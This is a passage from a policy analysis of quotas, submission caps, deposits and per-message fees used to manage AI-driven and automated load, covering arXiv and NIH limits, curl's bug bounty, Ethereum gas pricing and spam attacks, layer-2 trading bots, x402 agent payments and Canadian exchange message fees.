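### The burden on ordinary users

Honest subscribers often reach these limits in the middle of their work. In *Antigravity's usage quota is very restrictive*, a subscriber to Google's coding tool complained that users who ran out of their weekly quota had to buy extra credit or wait up to seven days. The subscriber said a few minutes of work could use up a limit, and a fault sometimes prevented agents from using the extra credit. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how a weekly limit can stop small jobs as well as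 large ones.

The rate at which usage consumes a quota can also change while the advertised price stays the same. In a GitHub bug report, the user mascarenhas wrote that custom agents were using up the Gemini quota four times as fast, for the same amount of text, as in the previous version of Antigravity's software. A subscriber using custom agents would then get a quarter of the work for the same fee. Such an increase would be a crude measure against abuse, because it would make resale less profitable but would also use up the quotas of honest custom-agent users just as fast per token.

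On 1 December 2026, Google reset the Gemini quotas of all Antigravity users and clarified its terms, according to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026). Developers may now call the unmodified tool from other agent software, but may not share or resell their personal quotas. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, acknowledged that the earlier terms had confused users. He said that penalties would affect only access to Antigravity, not other Google services, and that users could appeal. IT之家 does not connect the reset with the fourfold charge. Rules against resale restrict honest users less than a surcharge on all custom agents, if Google can tell resellers from honest users and corrects its mistakes.

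Tiers based on spending favour established businesses. Respan puts the thresholds for OpenAI's paid tiers at $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases. The top tier used to require $1,000, but $500 is still a large sum for an independent developer in a poor country. Some fraudsters would find it easier to pay, as a business expense. Anthropic's tiers depend instead on account history and standing, which take new customers time to build up.

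Stricter checks can also burden people who have little money. After the February discoveries, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because false accounts had most often come through them. Legitimate students and small companies must now pass these stricter checks too.

Customers in some countries can't buy access at any tier, and their governments have little influence over the decision. Ansari cites research that divides the world into a "Compute North", which can regulate how companies train AI, and a "Compute South", which can mostly regulate only how people use it. Usage limits are therefore among the few controls many poorer countries have, but a strict national quota could leave their developers with less access than competitors abroad.

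## Submission caps on papers, grants and bug reports

Research repositories, funding agencies and software projects can't control which AI model people write with, but they can limit how many submissions they accept from each person. All three face the same problem, because AI lets people write a submission with little effort while a person still has to judge it. 闻乐 (2026) recounts a case that *Nature* covered in February 2026, in which the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that had never taken place.

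Hiroki Naito, who proposed *Flow-by-Flow*, collects evidence that AI tools are increasing the load of submissions. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers shared before peer review), authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background.

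### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free online repository for preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators don't referee papers, but they check that each one meets basic scholarly standards and is in the right category. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

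arXiv began by restricting the papers that AI produces most easily. In late 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Many of the review articles it had been getting were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work by leaving it to referees elsewhere.

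In January 2026 arXiv also began requiring every new author to be endorsed by an established one. Previously, a university email address was enough. The change makes a second account harder to get, but Douceur's analysis of vouching implies that a dishonest insider could endorse any number of fake authors unless arXiv watches for it.

In May, arXiv then introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI text. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, some authors must get their papers through peer review before posting them, a requirement that typically applies to three papers.

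The ban works like a deposit, except that careless authors forfeit access to arXiv rather than money. Careful authors lose nothing, but someone has to find the evidence against careless ones. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv can do this at scale. Better models will probably also make the evidence harder to find by leaving fewer obvious traces.

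The cap on volume took effect on 1 October 2026. Each person may now submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three in progress at any time. The three-paper limit dates from 2024 (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Under that limit alone, one person could post about 30 papers a month if each cleared moderation in three days. Moderators could slow down individual authors, but only at their discretion.

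Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, explained that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). He said this could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

The cap's rules follow from this concern with moderators' time. Rejected papers count because a moderator has already looked at them. All subject categories share one allowance, and revised versions have a separate limit. A paper doesn't count if its submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it. Each paper uses up only its submitter's allowance, not its co-authors'. 闻乐 adds that arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines.

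Submissions to arXiv have not fallen so far. It received 42,152 in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. With at most two papers each, at least 21,000 people must have submitted in October, and the cap doesn't limit how many more can submit.

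Total volume is a poor measure of moderators' work, however. In an invented example, 30,000 people submit one paper a month, 300 people submit ten each, and each paper from the 300 takes three times as long to check. A cap of two papers a month would cut the number of papers by only 7%, which growth in other submissions could soon hide, but it would cut the work by 18%. Judging the real cap would require arXiv to publish how long papers wait and what share its moderators reject.

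### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, introduced a similar limit a year earlier. Since the deadline of 25 September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project), not counting training and conference grants. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had allowed investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It also does not consider applications that AI has substantially written to be the applicant's original ideas.

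NIH counts people differently from arXiv. An application with several lead investigators counts toward each one's limit of six applications, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). Revised versions of rejected applications also count. Researchers can be co-investigators or have other supporting roles on any number of applications.

Applications have still reached record levels. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 for the round that ended in May 2026, and more than 35,000 for January 2027 before small businesses had applied. NIH had expected the limit to affect relatively few investigators, so it could not have reduced the total by much. The limit did prevent anyone from again submitting 40 applications, as one person had.

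NIH review committees usually discuss about half of the applications they receive, but for the January round most committees will discuss 30–35%. With 35,000 applications, that means roughly 10,500 to 12,250 discussions instead of 17,500. Reviewers will still write critiques of every application. NIH first reduced discussions to clear a backlog after a lapse in government funding in 2025, and kept the reduction because the number of new applications kept growing.

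### Fees for extra papers and rewards for bugs

In 2026, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 per paper instead of capping submissions, but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper under submission. Because the waiver depends on every author, a group can't avoid the fee by changing who submits, and would have to leave someone off the author list.

The waiver doesn't protect every occasional author. A student whose only paper has a busy professor as co-author has to pay the fee or find someone else to pay it. For a student without funding, $100 may be a serious obstacle. A company that submits 50 papers owes $5,000, which is little compared with what it pays the people who wrote them.

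Some software projects have instead changed the reward for submitting. The makers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, used to pay people who reported security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs such "bug bounties". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the share of reports describing a real flaw had been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. If three people each spend half an hour on every report, finding one real flaw takes 10 hours of work at 15% and 30 hours at 5%.

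Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports, but instead decided to stop paying for them at the end of January 2026. In the break-even formula, this lowers the expected gain from a bad report but not its cost. By April, Stenberg was describing fewer worthless reports but many good ones, which also took hours a day to handle. AI models had improved in the meantime, so ending the bounty may not be why worthless reports declined. In March, HackerOne also paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for reports of flaws in open-source software.

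A refundable deposit would have preserved the reward for careful researchers. For example, a project could offer a $1,000 bounty and require a $50 deposit, which reporters would forfeit if the flaw weren't real. Someone who sends in guesses and is right once in 50 times would lose an average of $29 per report, while a researcher who is right four times in five would gain an average of $790. The project would have to judge reports fairly even though it profits from rejecting them, the same conflict of interest that Loder and colleagues found in attention bonds for email.

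### Why adding reviewers only buys time

Naito expresses the common problem as an inequality. An institution can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. NIH's shorter list of discussions shows one way to satisfy it when V rises: spend less time on each application. That may damage the results. When promotions leave patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid.

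The inequality becomes harder to satisfy if the workload, V × L, grows by a percentage each year while reviewers are added at a steady pace. In the simplest case, the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, so the number of years until overload is

ln(C ÷ present workload) ÷ ln(1.3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years, and doubling it again adds another 2.6. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would postpone the overload by only 11.4 years. Slower growth, by contrast, multiplies the time remaining. At 15% a year, it would last nearly 1.9 times as long.

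Naito infers that limiting growth is more effective than adding reviewers, but this depends on how much spare capacity there is.

| Present capacity | Years to overload at 30% growth | With twice the reviewers | With growth halved to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the workload | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 times the workload | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

An institution with little spare reviewing capacity gains more from doubling its reviewers than from slowing the growth in submissions. If it is already overloaded, slower growth alone won't clear the backlog, so it has to reduce the work or find more people to do it.

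### Longer submissions and patent claim fees

Limiting the number of submissions (V) also gives people a reason to make each one longer (L). An author allowed only two submissions a month may put more into each, and AI makes the extra pages easy to write.

Patent offices have experience with this because many charge more for larger applications. The European Patent Office charges for each page beyond the thirty-fifth and each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent protects) beyond the fifteenth. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that after the office introduced its fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Practitioners advise clients to merge claims to save money. At offices that charge for claims but in effect not for length, descriptions of inventions have been getting longer for two decades.

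The US Patent and Trademark Office tried a firmer limit in 2007 with a rule that entitled applicants to 25 claims, five of them independent. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

Merging papers can sometimes help reviewers. Some authors divide a single study into several thin "salami papers", which arXiv has complained about. If the cap leads an author to recombine three of these, a moderator reads one introduction instead of three, and the total work falls even though the merged paper is longer.

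To discourage bigger submissions, Naito proposes a complexity score that a computer can calculate by counting. For each feature, such as claims, pages or references, the office divides the submission's count by the median of earlier submissions. It raises any result below 1 to 1, so that a short list of references can't make up for a long text, and then multiplies the results. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims, three times the pages and half the references would score 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

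Nobody has tested the full score against actual review times. AI can also rewrite a document to satisfy several limits at once, so Naito expects applicants to learn to beat the score.

### A simulated delay of three years

Naito tested the design in a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed growth rates and other parameters. One strategy only adds and improves reviewers. The other also limits submissions per verified person and uses the complexity score. Overload arrived in year 5 under the reviewers-only strategy and in year 8 under the combined design (both medians), and the median gain was three years. The results change considerably with the assumptions:

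| Assumption | Simulations in which the design lasts longer | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of assumptions | 91% | 3 years |
| No ceiling on total submissions | 76% | 1 year |
| No complexity score | 16% | −1 year |
| Score cuts work by half at first, then fades over five years | 20% | 0 |
| Running the design takes nothing from hiring and training | 99% | 5 years |
| Review time per submission stays constant | 94.5% | at least 16 years |

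The negative figure comes from Naito's assumption that running the design leaves less money for reviewers. None of these numbers is a forecast, because the gain is most sensitive to how fast review time per submission grows and how long the score would keep working, and Naito had no data on either.

arXiv's experience casts doubt on another assumption. In the main simulation, the limit per person stops total volume from growing once it has doubled. But a limit per person does not cap the total when anyone may join, and arXiv set a new record in the first month of its own limit. The simulation without a ceiling, with its gain of one year, may therefore be closer to what an open repository can expect. arXiv's volume has also grown by about 40% a year since 2024, while the main simulation assumes 10% to 27%.

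Even where the design works, the institution in the median simulation lacks the capacity to meet half of all demand by year 10, compared with 82% if it relies on reviewers alone. By year 20, the figure is above 90% under every strategy. An institution can protect its reviewers by fixing their hours, for example at 100 a week, but the queue then grows without limit unless the institution also restricts what enters it.

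### Paying in hours instead of money

Some people have good reason to exceed a quota or submit something unusually complex. Naito objects to charging them money because wealth varies between submitters by orders of magnitude, whereas everyone's day has 24 hours. A fee high enough to matter to a rich company would shut out many others. Under Naito's alternative, a person would show an identity document at an office, wait there, show it again, and receive a passcode for one submission. The wait would be

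T × k

where T is a base time, such as two hours, and k is the submission's complexity score divided by the permitted score, but never less than 1. An ordinary submission beyond the quota would take two hours. One with eight times the permitted score would take 16, which the person could spread over several visits.

If a company hired people to wait, 100,000 extra submissions at two hours each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time workers for a year. At $30 an hour, that comes to $6 million, or $60 per submission. This would deter mass filings worth only a few dollars each, but not someone whose submission is worth $10,000. To deter that person at the same wage and with k at 2, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours by Naito's calculation.

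A $60 fee would cost that company the same and could pay for reviewers, while hours of waiting produce nothing. Waiting is better for applicants who have more time than money, but some people have less time to spare. Naito notes the heavy burden on people with disabilities and people in remote regions, and a parent with two jobs might prefer to pay.

Naito doesn't recommend adopting the waiting scheme as it stands. The scheme is meant to show that an institution could admit extra submissions without judging their content, using up reviewers' time or letting money set the limit. The simulation doesn't include waiting, so the three-year delay comes from the quota and the complexity score. Naito suggests that journals and private platforms try the quota and the score first, together with a fixed limit on reviewers' hours.

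### Borrowed co-authors and lone researchers

Large groups can get around arXiv's cap more easily than people who work alone. telescoper (2026) expects big collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. A group of 50 could submit 100 papers a month this way, while a mathematician working alone can submit two. This is a sensible use of the rules for a large experiment with many real results. A paper factory could also submit under other people's names, but it would need 20 willing people to post 40 papers in a month, each risking a ban.

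NIH allows each lead investigator six applications a year, so submitting 40 would take at least seven lead investigators. A researcher who has reached the limit could still take part as a co-investigator by asking a colleague to be the nominal lead. This is a bigger favour than submitting a paper for a friend, because the colleague would use up one of their own six applications and take responsibility for the project.

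The caps also restrict some people who have done nothing wrong. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there are explanations for their output. A junior researcher who handles the uploads for a whole laboratory may have no allowance left for independent work. Since arXiv counts rejections, anyone who misjudges its standards twice has to wait until the next month, and newcomers are the most likely to do so. Newcomers outside universities may also struggle to find an endorser. NIH counts revised applications, which is hardest on researchers who need several attempts to win a grant.

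These drawbacks have to be weighed against the delays everyone faced before the cap, when a good paper could wait weeks behind bad ones. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably produce. arXiv could let the allowance rise with an author's record of accepted papers, much as AI companies raise limits for established customers. That would help most of the prolific authors, but newcomers could still submit only two papers a month.

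## Transaction fees and deposits on blockchains, and agents that pay per request

A blockchain is a database of which many computers keep identical copies. Anyone can add transactions to a public blockchain, and programs can do so as easily as people, so most of these networks charge for every transaction. This makes them a long-running test of fees and deposits on automated users.

### Gas and congestion fees

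On Ethereum, which launched in 2015, users can run small programs as well as send money. Every computer in the network repeats each program's work, so Ethereum charges for each computational step in a unit called gas. The fee is the gas used multiplied by the price per unit (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2017, *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum*). Any transaction takes at least 21,000 gas, which cost about 13 cents at the paper's August 2017 prices.

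The sender also sets a gas limit, and the program stops when it reaches that limit. This keeps a faulty program from running forever, but a runaway agent can keep sending transactions until its wallet is empty. Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that mistakes are also permanent, because nobody can reverse a completed transaction.

Since August 2021, Ethereum has also adjusted the price of gas automatically to match demand, under a scheme that Buterin and Conner (2019), in *EIP 1559*, proposed. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, one every 12 seconds. Each block has a target size and, according to the *EIP 1559 FAQ*, a hard cap of twice the target. Every transaction pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and the fee changes after each block:

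new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (gas used − target) ÷ (8 × target))

In an example from the documentation of Cosmos, a blockchain toolkit that uses the same formula, the target is 5 million gas per block, and a block that uses 8 million raises the base fee from 1,000 units to 1,075. Each completely full block raises the fee by 12.5%, so a run of full blocks doubles it in about 72 seconds and multiplies it by about 360 in ten minutes. Flooding the network soon becomes very expensive, but everyone else pays the higher price too. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, by Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, found that in its first month the scheme met its goals on average but adjusted slowly to sudden bursts of demand.

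### The underpriced operations of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker found an operation that cost only 20 gas but made every computer in the Ethereum network read from its disk. Buterin (2016), in *Transaction spam attack*, reported that some blocks required about 50,000 of these reads and took 20 to 60 seconds to check. Block production fell to between a third and a half of its usual rate. A second operation, which cost no gas, let the attacker create about 19 million empty accounts that every computer had to store.

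The attacker paid little for this disruption. An Ethereum Foundation consultant quoted in CoinDesk's *So, Ethereum's Blockchain is Still Under Attack…* estimated that the attacker spent just over $3,000 on gas in roughly the first two weeks. Users had trouble getting transactions accepted, and Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, asked block producers to make blocks smaller temporarily, which left less room for everyone's transactions.

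Ethereum's developers raised the price of the first operation from 20 to 700 gas, and the price of the second from zero to 5,000 gas, plus 25,000 if it created an account. With these changes, creating 19 million accounts at the gas price Buterin recommended during the attack would have cost 11,400 ether, Ethereum's currency (more than $100,000 at the time).

The first round of price increases took effect on 18 October, but CoinDesk's *Ethereum Forks But Blockchain Attacks Keep On Coming* reported further attacks. A second round followed on 22 November and allowed the network to delete the empty accounts. According to ethos.dev, two versions of Ethereum's software handled some of the deletions differently, so the blockchain briefly split in two.

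Repricing stopped these attacks, but other operations remained too cheap. Chen and colleagues found that one kind of division took more than four times as long as another that cost the same gas. Prices also went out of date as the database grew and lookups took longer. In *Dodging a bullet*, Swende and Szilagyi (2021) disclosed that researchers had found a way in 2019 to make 10 million gas' worth of operations take up to 90 seconds to process. An attacker could have filled a block this way for a few ether. In April 2021, Ethereum raised the price of reading data that a transaction had not already read. Together with faster database software, this made the attack about 50 times less effective, while average costs rose by less than 1%.

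Flat fees on AI agents' actions would have the same weakness. A court that charged per letter would collect the same fee for a one-page letter as for a 4,000-page letter like those German social courts have received.

### Trading bots on cheap networks

In March 2024, an Ethereum upgrade sharply reduced fees on "layer-2" networks such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, which process transactions separately and then record them on Ethereum. Trading bots took advantage of the lower fees. These bots make money when a token sells at different prices on two exchanges. On Ethereum, a bot can usually look for a price gap before it sends a transaction. On layer-2 networks, it can't see other people's pending trades and has little time to react, so it sends a transaction that checks prices when it runs and trades only if it finds a gap.

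Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes one successful trade on Base that earned a bot 12 cents and cost it 2 cents in fees. The bot failed about 350 times for every success. If that trade was typical, the average attempt brought in 0.034 cents, so the average fee per attempt had to be lower than that for the bot to profit. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that the share of failed transactions on layer-2 networks rose from 5% to 10–20% after the upgrade.

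On OP Mainnet, Optimism's main network, Flashbots found that these bots used about 57% of gas and paid about 9% of fees. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) reports similar gas shares of 51% on Base and 55% on Optimism for early 2025. Bots pay so little partly because they rarely offer extra fees to move their transactions towards the front of a block.

Added capacity led bots to make more attempts. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its capacity by 11 million gas per second, and Flashbots calculated that bots used almost all of the increase. Using a different method and a longer period, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Blockspace Under Pressure* that bots used about half of the added capacity.

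*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) counted transactions whose only effect was to pay their own fees. From September 2023 to July 2025, these made up 37% of transactions on Base and 24% on Optimism, but only 2.6% on Ethereum. Ethereum's higher fees explain only part of the difference. Bots there can also bid for trades privately, and most losing bids never reach the blockchain.

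Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the bots on Base made money counting only successful trades, but only 28% did after subtracting the cost of failed attempts. Many operators therefore kept sending transactions that lost money overall, perhaps because they were experimenting or had not added up their failures. If misusers also misjudge their profits, a fee at the break-even level may take time to deter them.

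High fees did not prevent more lucrative abuse on Ethereum. Pahari and colleagues linked about 16% of its no-effect transactions, or 3.8 million, to phishing that plants look-alike addresses in people's payment histories. One victim who copies the wrong address may send enough money to cover the fees for many attempts.

### Base's minimum fee

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times by February. The dates below come from Base's *Configuration Changelog*. The changes come from Wang and colleagues, who compared equal periods before and after each step. A gwei is a billionth of an ether.

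| Date | Minimum price per unit of gas | Change in bots' gas use | Change in other gas use | Bots' share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | 0.0002 gwei | −40% | +9% | 27% → 17% |
| 18 December | 0.0005 gwei | −55% | +19% | 23% → 10% |
| 22 January | 0.001 gwei | +104% | −6% | 6% → 12% |
| 2 February | 0.002 gwei | +48% | −6% | 10% → 15% |
| 19 February | 0.005 gwei | −20% | −3% | 12% → 10% |

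Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices created more trading opportunities during the third and fourth steps. The bots' share mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. Because several things changed at once, the minimum fee may not explain the whole decline.

The bot that Flashbots described shows why the early steps could have had such a large effect. It earned 12 cents per successful trade and used about 132 million gas to do so, including failed attempts. With ether at $3,000, that gas would have cost at least 8 cents under the first minimum, 20 cents under the second and $2 under the last. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas, so even the last minimum added only about 0.03 cents to it. A fee per computational step, unlike a flat fee per message, can fall mainly on bots if they do far more computation than other users.

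Arbitrum had less success when it doubled its minimum gas price in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, bots' gas use fell by 23% and everyone else's by 16%, so bots' share of gas use hardly changed.

Flashbots, which develops auctions for blockchain trading, proposes letting bots see pending trades inside secure hardware that prevents them from trading ahead of users. Bots would bid for the place immediately after a trade, and losing bids would use no space on the blockchain. Wang and colleagues also discuss charging for the gas a transaction reserves instead of the gas it uses, as the Monad network does. Failed attempts often reserve far more than they use.

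### One person with many wallets

Many blockchain projects reward early users with free tokens, called an airdrop. Anyone can open wallets for free, so airdrops invite Sybil attacks. The attacker only has to pay for enough transactions to make each wallet look active.

In 2022, Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between networks, tried to stop people from using several wallets to claim more of its airdrop. Of the 43,058 wallets that qualified, it removed 10,253, or 24%, that it judged to belong to people who held several. Volunteers helped identify groups of these wallets in return for a share of the tokens saved.

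Such filters look for wallets that received money from the same source or made the same transactions in the same order. Honest people can fit either pattern. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that companies that manage wallets for customers' AI agents often fund them all from one account, as a farmer would. Paying volunteers for each wallet they expose also encourages them to accuse too many. Nobody can see who owns a wallet, so the number of honest users Hop excluded is unknown. If its filter had been wrong about 3% of 33,000 honest wallets, about 1,000 people would have lost their tokens.

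### Deposits that software can confiscate

Splitting a deposit among many wallets brings no such advantage, because ten deposits cost ten times as much as one. Ethereum has relied on deposits since 2022, when it replaced proof of work with proof of stake. Participants called validators each lock up at least 32 ether, take turns proposing blocks, and vote on blocks that others propose. They earn rewards in proportion to their deposits.

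A validator forfeits part of its deposit if it signs two different blocks for the same turn or casts two contradictory votes. This penalty is called slashing. The two signed messages are enough to prove the violation, and any participant can report them. The network's software then checks the signatures, deducts the penalty and expels the validator.

The immediate penalty used to be one ether out of 32. Since May 2025 it has been only 1/4,096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ether. A second penalty follows about 18 days later:

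second penalty = deposit × 3 × share of all deposits slashed within about 36 days

A validator that makes a mistake alone loses almost nothing more. If validators holding 1% of all deposits offend together, each loses another 3%, or 0.96 ether. If validators holding a third of all deposits offend together, they lose everything. Attacking the network takes many validators, so the formula penalizes coordinated offences much more heavily than isolated accidents.

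By late 2025, Ethereum had slashed roughly 500 validators out of more than a million. Most of their operators had made mistakes, such as running the same validator on two machines. The low number is weak evidence that slashing deters attacks, because a serious attack would require about a third of all deposits, so hardly anyone could attempt one.

### Which offences by AI agents could be proved this way

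Software could reliably punish an AI agent only if signed records alone proved the offence. Such offences include signing two conflicting orders for the same item, using a single-use token twice, and exceeding a spending limit the agent's owner had signed.

A rate limit can also be designed so that anyone who exceeds it exposes the key to their own deposit. In a design by Ethereum researchers, each user has a secret key that controls their deposit, and every message reveals one point on a line whose starting height is the key. Two points are enough to work out the line, but one is not. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. One message reveals that the height at step 2 is 13, and a second reveals that the height at step 5 is 22. Anyone can then calculate that the line started at 7 and use that key to claim the deposit. The slope changes each period, so a user who sends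 only one message per period keeps their key secret.

Most of the harms people worry about don't leave such proof. Whether a message is fraudulent depends on whether its claims are true, and whether a complaint is frivolous is a matter of judgement. Someone outside the system has to decide, as the recipient does with an attention bond. A signature also shows only which key signed a message, so if criminals hijack an honest person's agent, the software will confiscate the owner's deposit.

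Ethereum's second penalty might suit AI agents, because thousands of copies of one agent can fail in the same way at the same time. The penalty would give operators a reason to use different software. But it would also punish careful customers most severely when a popular agent had a fault they could not have known about. Researchers have begun to model deposits designed for AI agents.

Deposits favour the wealthy much more directly than quotas per person do. At the ether prices Ling and colleagues recorded between September 2025 and June 2026, the minimum deposit of 32 ether was worth about $56,000 to $139,000. Pooling services let people take part with less, but the companies running them gain influence over the network. Someone with a hundred times as much money can make a hundred times as many deposits and earn a hundred times the rewards. If the same rule applied to agents' messages,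 a rich company could send an almost unlimited number as long as it avoided provable offences.

### Payments for each web request

AI agents can also pay websites directly. The web's rules have long included an unused reply, 402, meaning "Payment Required". The x402 system, which dates from May 2025, uses this reply to charge agents. When an agent asks for a paid page or service, the website replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in USDC, a token worth one dollar, and a company called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and usually pays the gas.

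Cloudflare began testing a similar system, pay-per-crawl, in July 2025. A website's owner sets a price per page, a crawler either agrees to pay or gets an HTTP 402 ("Payment Required") response, and Cloudflare collects the money. Unlike an Anubis puzzle, the charge compensates the website. But a crawler that passes for an ordinary visitor pays nothing. At a tenth of a cent per page, an AI company would pay $10 to fetch 10,000 pages, while a non-profit archive would pay $1 million to copy a billion.

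To measure how much agents use x402 on Base, Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, an average of about 32 cents each. They then traced where the money came from and where it went.

| Where the money went | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 29.0 million (21%) | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
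| Within a group of linked wallets, but not a closed one | 87.2 million (64%) | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| Outside any group they could identify | 20.5 million (15%) | $12.8 million | 63 cents |

Ling and colleagues call only the first category fictitious. Three wallets that almost always paid themselves made 27 million of these payments in two weeks. The second could include companies moving money between their own customers' wallets, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions.

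One group in the second category, which advertises as lnpay, used 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group, so the payments cost about $6,900 in total, or 0.02 cents each. Public indexes rank services by their number of payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate the count. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators spent about $356,000 on gas for all 136.7 million payments. Inflating the count would have been more expensive if operators had paid for gas themselves.

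The largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Payments fell from an average of about 1.4 million a day in December to about 145,000 a day from January to June. Some of the largest groups stopped operating within days of the change, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fee from the effect of those groups stopping. Even a fee of a tenth of a cent per payment would have added about $31,600 to lnpay's $6,900.

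The amount of genuine use is very uncertain. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861, or about $670 a day, from wallets outside any identified group to services in the main public catalogue. Excluding only the provably fictitious payments gives an upper limit of $20.3 million. The true figure could be anywhere in between, because many legitimate services may not be in the catalogue.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) separately counted 91.5 million x402 transactions on Base over an earlier, overlapping period, so the large total doesn't depend on one team's method. But these counts can't show whether a website delivered what was paid for, or whether an AI agent was involved at all. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised by signature. To narrow down the transfers, Ling and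 colleagues counted only those submitted by known facilitators.

Behaviour also doesn't reliably show which payments are genuine. A legitimate AI agent may make identical payments at regular intervals, a pattern that investigators usually treat as suspicious. Ling and colleagues trained a model to detect suspicious behaviour, and it flagged 88% of the payers outside any identified group. They warn that the people who labelled its training examples may have shared the usual assumptions about how bots behave.

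x402 itself sets no limit on what a runaway agent may spend. The operator has to add one, either by putting little money in the wallet or by using a service that checks a budget before it signs each payment. Amazon's cloud division has offered such a service since August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

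## Message fees and order limits for trading algorithms

Trading bots on blockchains have older counterparts on stock exchanges, where software has traded shares for decades without a person approving each order. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) cites testimony to the US Congress that American markets processed about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000, and up to 5 million a second at peak times in late 2012. Regulators have responded by charging for messages and capping the speed and exposure of trading software. Exchanges record every order, so researchers can measure the effects of these measures much more precisely than they can for email or web crawlers.

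### Canada's charge for each message

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which monitored the country's stock markets, had recovered its costs by billing brokers and exchanges according to trading volume. On 1 April 2012, it also began charging for every message, meaning any order, change, cancellation or trade. IIROC said the new fees better reflected what drives the cost of regulation, according to Flanagan (2012) in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*. That April, a message cost about 0.022 cents and a trade 5.5 cents. Malinova and colleagues estimate that a typical trade of 200 shares had previously cost 2.2 cents.

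The charge mattered most to market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same share and earn the difference between the two prices, the bid-ask spread. Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $19.99 and sell at $20.01. If good news raises the share's value to $20.10, a faster trader can buy at $20.01, and the market maker loses 9 cents a share unless it cancels its offer in time. Market makers therefore revise their offers constantly, and most of their messages never lead to a trade. If each revision costs money, they revise less often, run a greater risk of trading at an outdated price, and widen the spread to cover that risk.

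Malinova and colleagues compared March with April for 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange, whose records link every message to a trader's identifier. Of 3,516 identifiers, they classified 94 as message-intensive because they ranked in the top 5% both for total messages and for messages per trade. On average, each of the 94 sent 250,000 messages a day and made about 5,000 trades.

Trades, quotes and cancellations together fell by about 30%. Trades alone fell by only 10%, from 6.0 to 5.4 a minute for the average stock. Spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, widened by 9%. Someone who bought $10,000 worth of shares at the seller's price now paid about $7.00 more than the midpoint of those two prices, up from about $6.40.

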